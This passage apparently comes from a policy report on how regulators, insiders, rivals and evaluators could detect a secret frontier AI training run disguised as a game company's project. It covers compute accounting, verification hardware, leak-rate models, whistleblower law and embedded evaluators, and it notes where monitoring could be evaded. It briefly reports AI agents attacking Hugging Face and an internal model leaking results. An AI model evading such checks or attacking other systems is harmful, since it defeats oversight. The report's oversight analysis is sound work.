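The method is promising, but Seferis and Fist argue for it from assumptions and haven't tested it on real frontier jobs. It adds up each customer's jobs, so it fails if identity checks don't link accounts that belong to the same customer. Customers can also use several providers, which share only some of this information. The main technical weakness is training split into parts that exchange very little data. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite cut this exchange about 500-fold, but they used only four servers of eight chips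 each and models of up to a billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards.

Providers' records might also help a government learn about computing abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. The US government could ask these companies about customers in dozens of countries, although a foreign government might object. Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for more than half of the projects.

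None of this applies to the game company, because it owns and runs its own chips. Only its employees have the usage records, and the company is keeping the project secret.

### Checking chips that the company runs itself

An inspector could ask for a company's internal records. Large clusters use software that assigns jobs to chips, and it normally logs which job ran where, for how long and who started it. Together with the code, these logs would show the company's work in great detail, unless the company had edited them. Even an honest company would worry about letting outsiders read its most valuable code. Officials would also need the legal power to demand the records, and California's law, for example, gives them no right to enter a data centre.

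An inspector can test a log by repeating part of the work. The company hands over the code, the data and saved copies of the model from different points in training. The inspector picks a few short stretches at random, reruns each from the earlier copy and checks that the result matches the later one. This takes much less computing than repeating the whole run, and the company doesn't know in advance which stretches the inspector will choose. Baker and colleagues consider this a promising method, but researchers still have to develop ways to recognise code and data designed to defeat it. The rerun also needs a computer that both sides trust, since the company won't want its model copied and the inspector won't want to rely on the company's machines.

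An inspector can confirm that a declared job is genuine by repeating it, but that won't reveal jobs the company left out. The game company would readily let an inspector repeat the training of its character models. The inspector also needs to know whether the declared jobs account for all of the chips' time.

Baker and colleagues organise their scheme around this distinction. They argue that a verifier has to establish that declared models are what the company says they are, that those models pass the required tests, that known data centres are doing nothing undeclared, and that there are no secret data centres. A cheat will choose the check that is easiest to evade, so the scheme is only as strong as its weakest check. The game company would try to evade the third, by using a known data centre for undeclared work.

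They propose six layers of verification, which are largely independent so that one can catch what another misses:

- Security features inside the chips could keep a protected record of the code that ran.
- Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through, so that an inspector could compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs of activity, and an inspector could compare the total with what the declared jobs should need.
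- Whistleblower programmes could give employees a safe way to report undeclared work.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could use their own sources.

Baker and colleagues designed this for agreements in which one government checks another, but they say a private company could also be inspected. It applies only to projects that run thousands of advanced chips for months, and the game company's project is easily large enough. Any one layer, if fully implemented, could in principle be enough, but they don't claim that any of the hardware layers is ready. They expect that a determined company could get around the measures built into or attached to the chips until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. The layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues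 drew on 18 expert interviews, and RAND published the work as a working paper before formal peer review.

A more recent proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), would put an inspection device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. As data passes, the device would calculate a *hash*, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.

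The inspector keeps only hashes of the data, which stays with the company. Later, the inspector can pick some hashes and ask the company to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it against the company's account without showing it to the inspector. If the company has altered or deleted any of that data, the hashes won't match. Optical splitters on the cables let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a chip the other made.

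The design could work for 100,000 chips or more, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Nobody has built it yet. It depends on physical monitoring to ensure the building has no other connection, and small amounts of information could still leave the building hidden in ordinary-looking traffic.

The device also wouldn't stop the company from training a secret model. It is meant to make the results difficult to take out of the building, which would matter a great deal to someone planning to sell the model or use it elsewhere, but less to a team that reads the model's answers on site. The record would still be very useful against the game company, because it would show how much output the game's AI really sends to players.

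| Check | What it can show | Access it needs | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer checks | Who rents the chips | The provider's account records | Yes, with uneven sharing between providers |
| Detection of split jobs | Whether several rented jobs may be one training run | Usage records from every provider involved | The data mostly exists, but the method is untested on frontier jobs |
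| Logs and code review | What the company says each chip did | The company's internal records | Yes, but the company controls the logs |
| Repeating part of a job | Whether a declared job is genuine | Code, data, saved models and a trusted computer | Partly, with unsolved ways to cheat |
| Records of outside traffic | What entered and left the building | A device on every connection, and physical monitoring | As a design only |
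| Security features in chips | What code ran | Chips that both sides trust | Simple versions exist, but not secure enough for this |
| Devices between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Equipment inside the data centre | Not in a tested form |
| Power and other sensors | Whether declared work adds up to the chips' activity | Equipment inside the data centre | Power meters do, but the analysis needs more research |
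| Staff and intelligence sources | Potentially anything those people know | People willing to talk, or spies | Yes, with uncertain results |

### Does the game account for the chips?

An inspector can compare how much computing the game needs with how much the chips can do, a useful check that requires very little technology.

Suppose the company says its characters run on a model with 10^10 (ten billion) active parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model, and the active ones are used to process each *token*, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. The company also says the model handles 10^12 tokens a day. That figure is generous, because with ten million daily players it comes to 100,000 tokens each, about as many words as a novel, counting both what the model reads and what it writes.

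Seferis and Fist give the usual rule for the cost of training, which is about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of the six come from running the model forwards to get an answer, and the rest from working backwards to correct it. A model that only talks to players needs just the forward part:

10^12 tokens × 2 operations × 10^10 parameters = 2 × 10^22 FLOP per day

The game therefore needs 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days. The company's chips can do about 3 × 10^26 in that time, so the game accounts for 0.6% of their capacity, or about 600 of the 100,000 chips. This assumes that each chip peaks at 10^15 operations a second. Epoch's figure for an H100 is nearly twice that at the lower precision now common in training, and using it would make the unexplained share slightly larger.

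The company can fairly object that the calculation is too strict. Chips that answer players in real time usually work less efficiently than chips in a training run. If they achieve 10% of their peak performance instead of 40%, the game needs 2,400 chips. Many players log on in the evening, and if demand in the busiest hour is three times the average, the game needs 7,200. A careful company might also keep a second full set in case the first fails, bringing the total to 14,400. These allowances raise the explained share from 0.6% to about 14%, but more than 85,000 chips still have no declared purpose.

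The answer depends heavily on the two numbers the company supplied, the size of the model and the number of tokens. If the model had 10^11 active parameters instead of 10^10, then with the same allowances the game would need 144,000 chips, more than the company owns. The inspector therefore has to check both numbers. A reliable record of outside traffic would help check the number of tokens, because players' conversations have to leave the building to reach them. Running a copy of the character model on a known computer would confirm how much computation each token takes.

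If both numbers are right, the gap between them gives officials a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the company is hiding anything. The company may have bought chips early for a sequel or overestimated demand. Epoch finds that data centres' average power use is typically only 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The company might also rent chips to other firms or use them for legitimate research into better characters.

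Some of these explanations are easy to test. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so if the building's meter shows that it ran close to full power for three months, most of the chips were working and weren't spare capacity. A company that rents out chips will have contracts, invoices and customers who can confirm the arrangement. The pattern of electricity use may also help an inspector distinguish a game from a training run, because a game gets busier and quieter as its players wake and sleep, while a training run keeps going at a steady rate. A game with players in every time zone would look steadier too.

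Research is harder to rule out as an explanation for the computing. Training the character model on 10^13 tokens would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so even 20 training runs would use only about 4% of the available compute. But the company might say that it is training a much larger model to generate entire game worlds as the player moves through them. That would be a plausible project for a game studio, it could occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and its power use would look the same as the hidden run's.

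To tell the two apart, the inspector would have to examine the model. One that draws landscapes but can't write software or solve mathematical problems probably isn't a secret attempt at AGI. The inspector would also need to check, by repeating parts of the training job, that the chips had spent three months training this model and that it wasn't a decoy. Even then, the result could be ambiguous, because a model that makes convincing game characters needs some general knowledge and conversational skill, and a very good one is hard to distinguish from a general-purpose assistant.

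Accounting for compute also leaves a margin of error, which matters more at bigger companies. Suppose inspectors can account for 90% of the chips' work. At the game company, the remaining 10% is 3 × 10^25 FLOP every 90 days. That is above the European threshold, though a hidden team would need 300 days to reach the American one. At a developer with a million similar chips, the same 10% would be 3 × 10^26 FLOP every 90 days, enough for the game company's entire training run. A method that works well at the game company could therefore miss a second, secret model at a large AI developer.

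## Would employees give the project away?

An audit of the chips can leave doubt about what they computed, but anyone on the game company's hidden team could quickly resolve that doubt by talking. The company's leaders would therefore worry about how many people know, how likely each is to talk, and whether outsiders would believe someone who did.

### How long a secret lasts

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that hoaxes needing hundreds of thousands of participants, such as a faked moon landing, would soon collapse, but the same arithmetic applies to a company. In slightly simplified form:

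chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−pNt)

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, *t* is the number of years they have to keep it, and *p* is each person's chance of giving it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of leaks. If people leak independently of one another, the chance of no leak is e^(−pNt), where e is about 2.718.

Grimes's own formula uses 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* as the yearly rate instead of *pN*. The two are nearly equal when *pN* is small. When *pN* is large, his version gives odd results because its rate can never exceed 1, so even a secret shared by a million people would have a 37% chance of surviving its first year. The simpler rate, *pN*, has no such limit.

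Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published five weeks after the original, fixes a different mistake. The original gave wrong answers when the number of people who know changes over time. The corrected version adds up the risk moment by moment, which in the simpler formula means replacing *Nt* with total person-years. His results for groups of constant size didn't change.

The leak rate matters most, and Grimes estimated it from three American scandals. His lowest figure comes from the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people had kept the secret for six years, with a 50% chance of exposure over that time. That gives about 4 leaks per million people per year. At this rate, a secret kept by 1,000 people has about a 2% chance of being exposed within five years.

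He chose the numbers to favour the secret-keepers. The 30,000 figure is the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 1,000 knew, the rate would be about 30 times higher. His highest estimate, 245 per million, comes from the case of flawed forensic work at an FBI laboratory with 500 staff.

A project known to 300 people has an even chance of exposure within a year if *p* is about 0.0023 (Grimes's exact formula gives 0.0039). That is more than 500 times the PRISM figure, but it is plausible. If we take the "few hundred" people who knew about Google's Dragonfly as 300 and assume the project lasted a year, Grimes's method gives the same 0.0023. Uber's Greyball, with perhaps 50 people over three years, gives twice that.

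| Who knows, and for how long | 4 per million (PRISM) | 245 per million (FBI laboratory) | 2,300 per million (Dragonfly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people, 90 days | Under 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 50 people, 3 years | 0.06% | 4% | 29% |
| 300 people, 1 year | 0.1% | 7% | 50% |
| 300 people, 3 years | 0.4% | 20% | 87% |
| 1,000 people, 5 years | 2% | 71% | Over 99.9% |

If 50 people knew, the game company's single 90-day run would probably stay secret even at the highest rate. Over several years and several runs, whether the project would stay secret depends almost entirely on which column is right.

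### Why AI companies may leak more

The PRISM rate may well not apply to an AI company. Surveillance staff pass background checks, face prison for talking and have few other employers who want their skills. AI researchers change jobs often, have friends at rival companies and, if they talk, mostly risk their careers and shares. Some already talk to reporters, as the two dozen or more people who spoke to Mills did.

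Turnover also adds to the number of people who know about the project, because those who leave still remember it. If 60 members of a 300-person team leave each year and the company replaces them, 480 people will know after three years. Under the corrected model, this raises the chance of exposure at the Dragonfly rate from 87% to 93%.

On the other hand, we know about Dragonfly and Greyball because somebody talked, so their leak rates are probably too high for secrets in general. Nobody inside Volkswagen exposed its software in about seven years. A company could also choose discreet people for a hidden team and pay them well. And the staff who talk to reporters about the mood at OpenAI are taking a smaller step than someone who reveals a project whose existence is secret. But the stakes of AGI make a leak more likely, since an employee who thinks the project could kill people has more reason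 to speak than one who dislikes a censored search engine.

Grimes also assumes that leaks are independent and that one is enough to end the secret. Neither assumption is safe here, because one resignation can prompt others and outsiders may ignore a true report. If outsiders believe only one report in three, the chance that a 300-person project is exposed within a year falls from 50% to about 21%.

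### What the law does for an insider

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose case against secret AGI projects appears earlier, risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little help. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about broad confidentiality agreements, and about whistleblower laws that protect people who report crimes but not people who report dangers that are still legal.

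California's SB 53 closed part of that gap. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the law's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. It also may not sign a contract that prevents such a report. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

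It is unclear whom that definition covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The hidden team at the game company may have no one with safety duties.

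But California also has an older law that protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government, and LawAI explains that this now includes breaches of SB 53. The game company breaks SB 53 by training its model without publishing a framework. Any engineer on the hidden team can report that without having to show that the model might kill more than 50 people. If a developer files all its documents but its newest model frightens an employee, she has a harder case to make. So the law is more useful for exposing a disguised project than for exposing risks that a developer can lawfully keep quiet about. It is much less useful at a start-up that earns too little to be required to publish a framework.

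The protection has gaps that matter to a nervous employee:

- It leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
- It protects reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, which is how the public learned of Dragonfly and Greyball.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation. The employee can also sue for damages, and the company may then have to prove that it had other reasons for what it did.
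- Nothing requires the Attorney General's office to keep a whistleblower anonymous, though SB 53 does exempt covered employees' reports from public records requests, according to the bill text published by Sidley, a law firm.

Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for internal reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company updates the employee every month and tells its directors about reports at least quarterly, except any director the report accuses. This could help at OpenAI, where the directors may not know what a team has done. But at the game company, the leaders are running the secret project, and setting up the channel would mean admitting that the company is a frontier developer.

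From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The summaries should eventually show whether anyone uses the law, but not how well the state follows up. LawAI doubts that the Attorney General has a clear mandate to act on a danger when no company has broken a law.

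In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if the sender prefers. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to reports about the AI Act since August 2026, also protects whistleblowers' relatives. LawAI regrets that SB 53 doesn't protect them, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

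An employee's report to the European Commission about the hidden model might lead to no action if the game company used the model only internally. A report that the model also voiced the game's characters would be far more useful, because the Commission could then treat the company as a provider.

### The unfinished federal law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to create one for AI. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and that the threshold is well below California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

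The bill would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to pass it quickly in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) mentions another possible route, a House package of more than 20 AI proposals that includes support for whistleblowers.

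Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier AI safety laws, but warns that divided government makes the result uncertain.

### What a confidentiality agreement can't forbid

An employee who has signed a non-disclosure agreement is often still allowed to tell some people, though she may not realize it. Besides SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts, a federal securities rule forbids anyone, including a private company, to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible violation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which companies use against thieves, also gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to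 a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of the law.

These limits cover reports of suspected violations to officials and lawyers, but they don't give an employee the right to hand the same documents to a newspaper. Even an unenforceable agreement can deter people, since few employees will go to court against an employer with billions of dollars. Grassley's bill would help by letting employees take retaliation cases to court even if they had agreed to private arbitration.

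### Looking for people who know

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research. Eight concern covert projects, with whistleblowers at the top of that group. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find such a project. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which adopted a strict secrecy policy in 2018.

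Scher assumes that an international agreement has halted the development of superintelligence. The research would be a crime, perhaps with prison sentences, and he guesses that effort on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. An employee who reported a secret project would be reporting something that nearly everyone knew was illegal. Today the game company's engineer would be reporting a missing document about work that several companies advertise. Scher's methods could still be used today, but with less support from the law and social pressure.

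A reward set as a percentage of a fine will persuade few employees if the fine is small. Scher's model is the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward. If California paid 30% of its maximum $1 million fine, the whistleblower would get $300,000, a small fraction of the value of the shares Kokotajlo put at risk. A reward of 10–30% of the EU's possible $300 million fine on the game company would be $30–90 million.

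Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers from projects run or protected by a government, and to their families. Asylum would have been valuable to Biopreparat's scientists, but it would be of little use to a Californian engineer unless her own government was helping to keep the secret.

Interviews don't depend on anyone deciding to come forward. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff at a site. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide, or perhaps only a few thousand, have skills relevant to frontier AI, so questioning the most important of them is feasible. He also lists polygraphs as an option, which the CIA and the NSA require their staff to take. He concedes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening, and suggests using a suspicious result only as a reason to investigate further.

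Scher proposes that organisations that have declared themselves regularly state that no forbidden research is under way, with each statement signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions. As a precedent, American company law requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify financial reports personally, and they can go to prison for lying. Scher thinks the statements would be cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

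Signed statements have another weakness when a company uses a cover project, because managers could sign in good faith without knowing about the hidden work. At the game company, this could be true of the five managers from marketing, art, finance, personnel and customer support. The statement would be stronger evidence if each person certified something they knew directly. The head of the data centre could state how many chips ran each kind of work, and the head of the game's servers could state how many chips players needed. To keep the secret, the company would have to deceive both of them or persuade one to commit a crime.

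### Would AI workers keep the secret better?

The number of people who know about the project might fall below the hundreds if AI systems do most of the research, because a few scientists could direct thousands of them. AI systems don't move to other employers or meet with reporters. A company can also keep them inside the building and record everything they write, conditions that few human researchers would accept. Secrecy would then add much less to wages and reduce productivity much less.

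The leak model supports part of this. At the Dragonfly rate, a project with 300 people has an 87% chance of being exposed over three years. If AI workers let the company start with 30 people instead, the chance falls to 19%.

Replacing researchers with AI makes secrecy easier mainly for a project that begins small. If 300 researchers already know about the project and the company replaces 270 of them, all 300 still know, and the 270 may now be resentful. Even in a small project, AI can't replace the owner who approves the spending or the executives who maintain the cover, and somebody has to keep the data centre running.

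AI workers can leak too, as OpenAI found when one of its internal models posted results on GitHub. In Grimes's model, an accidental leak counts as much as a deliberate one. A company that used thousands of AI agents would have fewer people to watch but many more processes that could leak information by accident.

The timing is also uncertain. Scher writes that humans still matter in frontier research, although he expects this to change substantially within several years. He adds that once AI systems can do the research on their own, a secret project needs only compute. Outsiders would then have fewer people to question, so they would have to rely more on finding and checking chips.

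The behavior of the people who remained is hard to predict. A company could choose its 30 most loyal employees and make them very rich, which would lower the leak rate. But each would see more of the project than one researcher among 300 does, and so would have more to reveal and better evidence. On balance, the claim is probably right for a new project with few people, but only if AI systems become good enough to do most of the work. It doesn't hold for an existing developer that wants to hide a well-known project.

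### The employee who has been deceived

Most of the game company's staff would have no secret to keep, because they would believe the cover story. Grimes counts only people who know about the deception, so these employees would not add to *N*.

These employees may still know something useful. A technician may notice that the chips run near full power at four in the morning, when few people are playing. She has no reason to think this is illegal, and if she asks, her manager can tell her that the studio is training new characters. If she reports it anyway, the law may not protect her. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause" to believe that the company has violated the act or created a catastrophic danger, and an odd electricity reading is weak evidence of either.

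Employees who suspect nothing can still reveal a cover project if an inspector combines what they know. The technician knows how heavily the company's 100,000 chips are used, and a programmer on the game knows how many tokens the characters produce each day. Neither can work out alone that the game needs at most a small share of the chips. An inspector who interviewed both could work it out without asking either to accuse anyone. Interviews are therefore better than a hotline for detecting a cover project, because a hotline depends on someone already suspecting the truth.

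### Would anyone believe the report?

A member of the hidden team might say publicly that a video-game company has a secret model close to AGI. Readers who have heard many exaggerated claims about AI over the years could easily mistake hers for a marketing stunt, or for the delusion of someone who has spent too long talking to a chatbot.

The company could also reply that she had misunderstood an ambitious research project or had a grudge. Outsiders often can't judge such disputes. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had other reasons, which she disputes, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove whether the dismissal was retaliation.

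Employees' statements about what a model can do are the easiest to dismiss, since nobody outside the project can test the model. Records are harder to dismiss, especially training logs, internal messages from named people, or the model's own work on a problem that experts can check. A second employee who independently gives the same account would also help a great deal. Fame helps too. Kokotajlo's warnings about OpenAI carried weight partly because everybody knew that OpenAI was trying to build AGI. An unknown engineer at a game studio would first have to convince people that the subject was worth investigating.

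Her strongest evidence is also what the company most wants to keep secret. She has some legal protection if she gives it to an official or a lawyer, but showing it to the public is much riskier. Her report may then depend on one office having enough technical knowledge to recognise what she has brought. The office will find it easier to act if she reports facts it can check for itself, such as how many chips the company owns, what share of them the game uses and when the other work began.

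## What could rival firms and industry bodies notice and do?

An engineer at a rival AI company could judge the whistleblower's account more easily than most officials could, because she knows what it takes to train a frontier model. Her employer might even notice signs of the project before anyone talked, since it competes with the game company for researchers and chips. But the rival has fewer ways to act on a suspicion. The industry has set up several arrangements for checking AI developers since 2023, but they depend on the developer agreeing to take part.

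### Signs in ordinary business

Rivals would probably notice the hiring first. Managers know which of their staff have left and can usually find out where they went. If twenty specialists in training very large models joined the same game studio within a year, their former colleagues would talk about it. These would be odd hires even for a studio that paid well and wanted better characters, because it would mainly need people who can make small models run quickly and cheaply, and would have much less use for experts in running 100,000 chips at once.

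Rivals also wait for chips from the same supplier, and a company whose delivery is late may ask whose order was ahead of its own. Shared suppliers sometimes reveal a customer's plans by accident. In December 2016, a supplier mistakenly copied Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, on an email containing drawings of a circuit board for Uber. Waymo thought the board looked very similar to its own and sued Uber. A large chip order is weaker evidence than a drawing like that, because a game company can have honest reasons for placing one.

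If the company rented its chips, it might rent them from a rival, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing and develop AI models. Their cloud divisions might recognise a training run from the usage records. But cloud contracts normally restrict what the provider may do with such information, and a provider that passed it to its own AI researchers would risk being sued and losing the trust of other customers.

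A gap in scientific publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British articles on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A rival would learn less this way now, because the leading AI companies already publish little about their training methods and nobody expects papers from a game studio. The rival might notice that a prolific researcher stopped publishing after joining the studio, but that also happens when researchers become managers.

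Finally, a rival can buy the game and test it, though this would catch only a careless company. If the characters could solve hard mathematical problems, the studio would have access to a better model than it admits. It might be renting that model from another developer, or it might have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

Several of these signs together are weaker evidence than they look, because one honest plan can produce them all. A studio that planned to generate whole game worlds with a large model would hire the specialists, buy the chips and say little about it. Suppose that one innocent studio in twenty shows each sign. If the signs were independent, only one innocent studio in 8,000 would show any particular three, but since they tend to appear together, the share would be higher.

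### How far a rival may look

American trade secret law allows a company to study a competitor's product, take it apart or invent the same thing independently. It forbids theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. A rival may therefore read the game company's job advertisements and building permits, but may not pay one of its engineers for the training logs. It may hire the engineer if it doesn't ask for the company's secrets.

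Even observing a rival's site can be unlawful. In 1969, photographers working for a client they refused to name flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas and took pictures of it. DuPont feared that the pictures would reveal its secret method of making methanol. A federal appeals court ruled that DuPont could sue, although the photographers hadn't trespassed. But the plant was unfinished and its equipment was exposed, so a rival that buys ordinary satellite images of a finished data centre is in a much safer legal position.

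A rival with good reason to suspect a hidden project can report it to a regulator. Officials will wonder about the rival's motives, because an investigation would hurt a competitor, so the rival should bring facts they can check. It may prefer to say nothing and speed up its own work instead.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement on sharing information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to their systems, and capabilities that might cause serious harm.

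A warning about capabilities could reveal to other members that an unreleased model exists. But each member decides what to pass on, and the Forum has announced no inspections and no penalty for silence. A member could share a software flaw every month without ever mentioning its best model. The Forum's founding announcement opened membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, so the game company couldn't apply without dropping its cover.

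### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are a stronger check. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders continuing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

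Anthropic started with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and that METR would publish its findings. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

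OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will first look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

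Several safety researchers said that these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes the more basic problem that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main job Amodei had described.

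Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers can at least learn that something is missing.

A company with evaluators might still hide a second, stronger model. An assessor studying one declared training run would have no reason to come across it. METR has a better chance at Anthropic because its team can look around, but its access is like an employee's, and a company with a secret team has already hidden the work from most employees. An evaluator with ordinary employee access at the game company would believe that the company was really making a game. To find the hidden model, the evaluator would need a complete record of what every chip had run.

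The evaluators also have limited time. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and another researcher had six days on site to investigate, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of established procedure.

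### Auditors for the White House, and a list of auditors

Executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

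The outside auditor judges whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could do that honestly for every declared model without learning of an undeclared one. The Accord sets no penalty for breaking it, but a signatory that falsely told investors it was complying could be committing fraud. Signatories are also subject to other laws. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents.

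A public register could make auditors more accountable. California's Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law. The agency would publish their details and take reports of misconduct. But a register doesn't oblige any company to hire an auditor, and SB 53 doesn't require an audit. Companies could also choose the most lenient auditor on the register. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a legal duty to hire an independent evaluator, along with a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping". Assigning evaluators would help more against a company that wants to show only part of its work than against the game company, which would first have to admit that it needed an evaluator.

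### A common limit on progress

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on how far they may go. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published OpenAI's internal scores on a measure he thinks the whole industry could use.

To calculate a model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts text, a tester runs the model over text that it hasn't seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Using natural logarithms:

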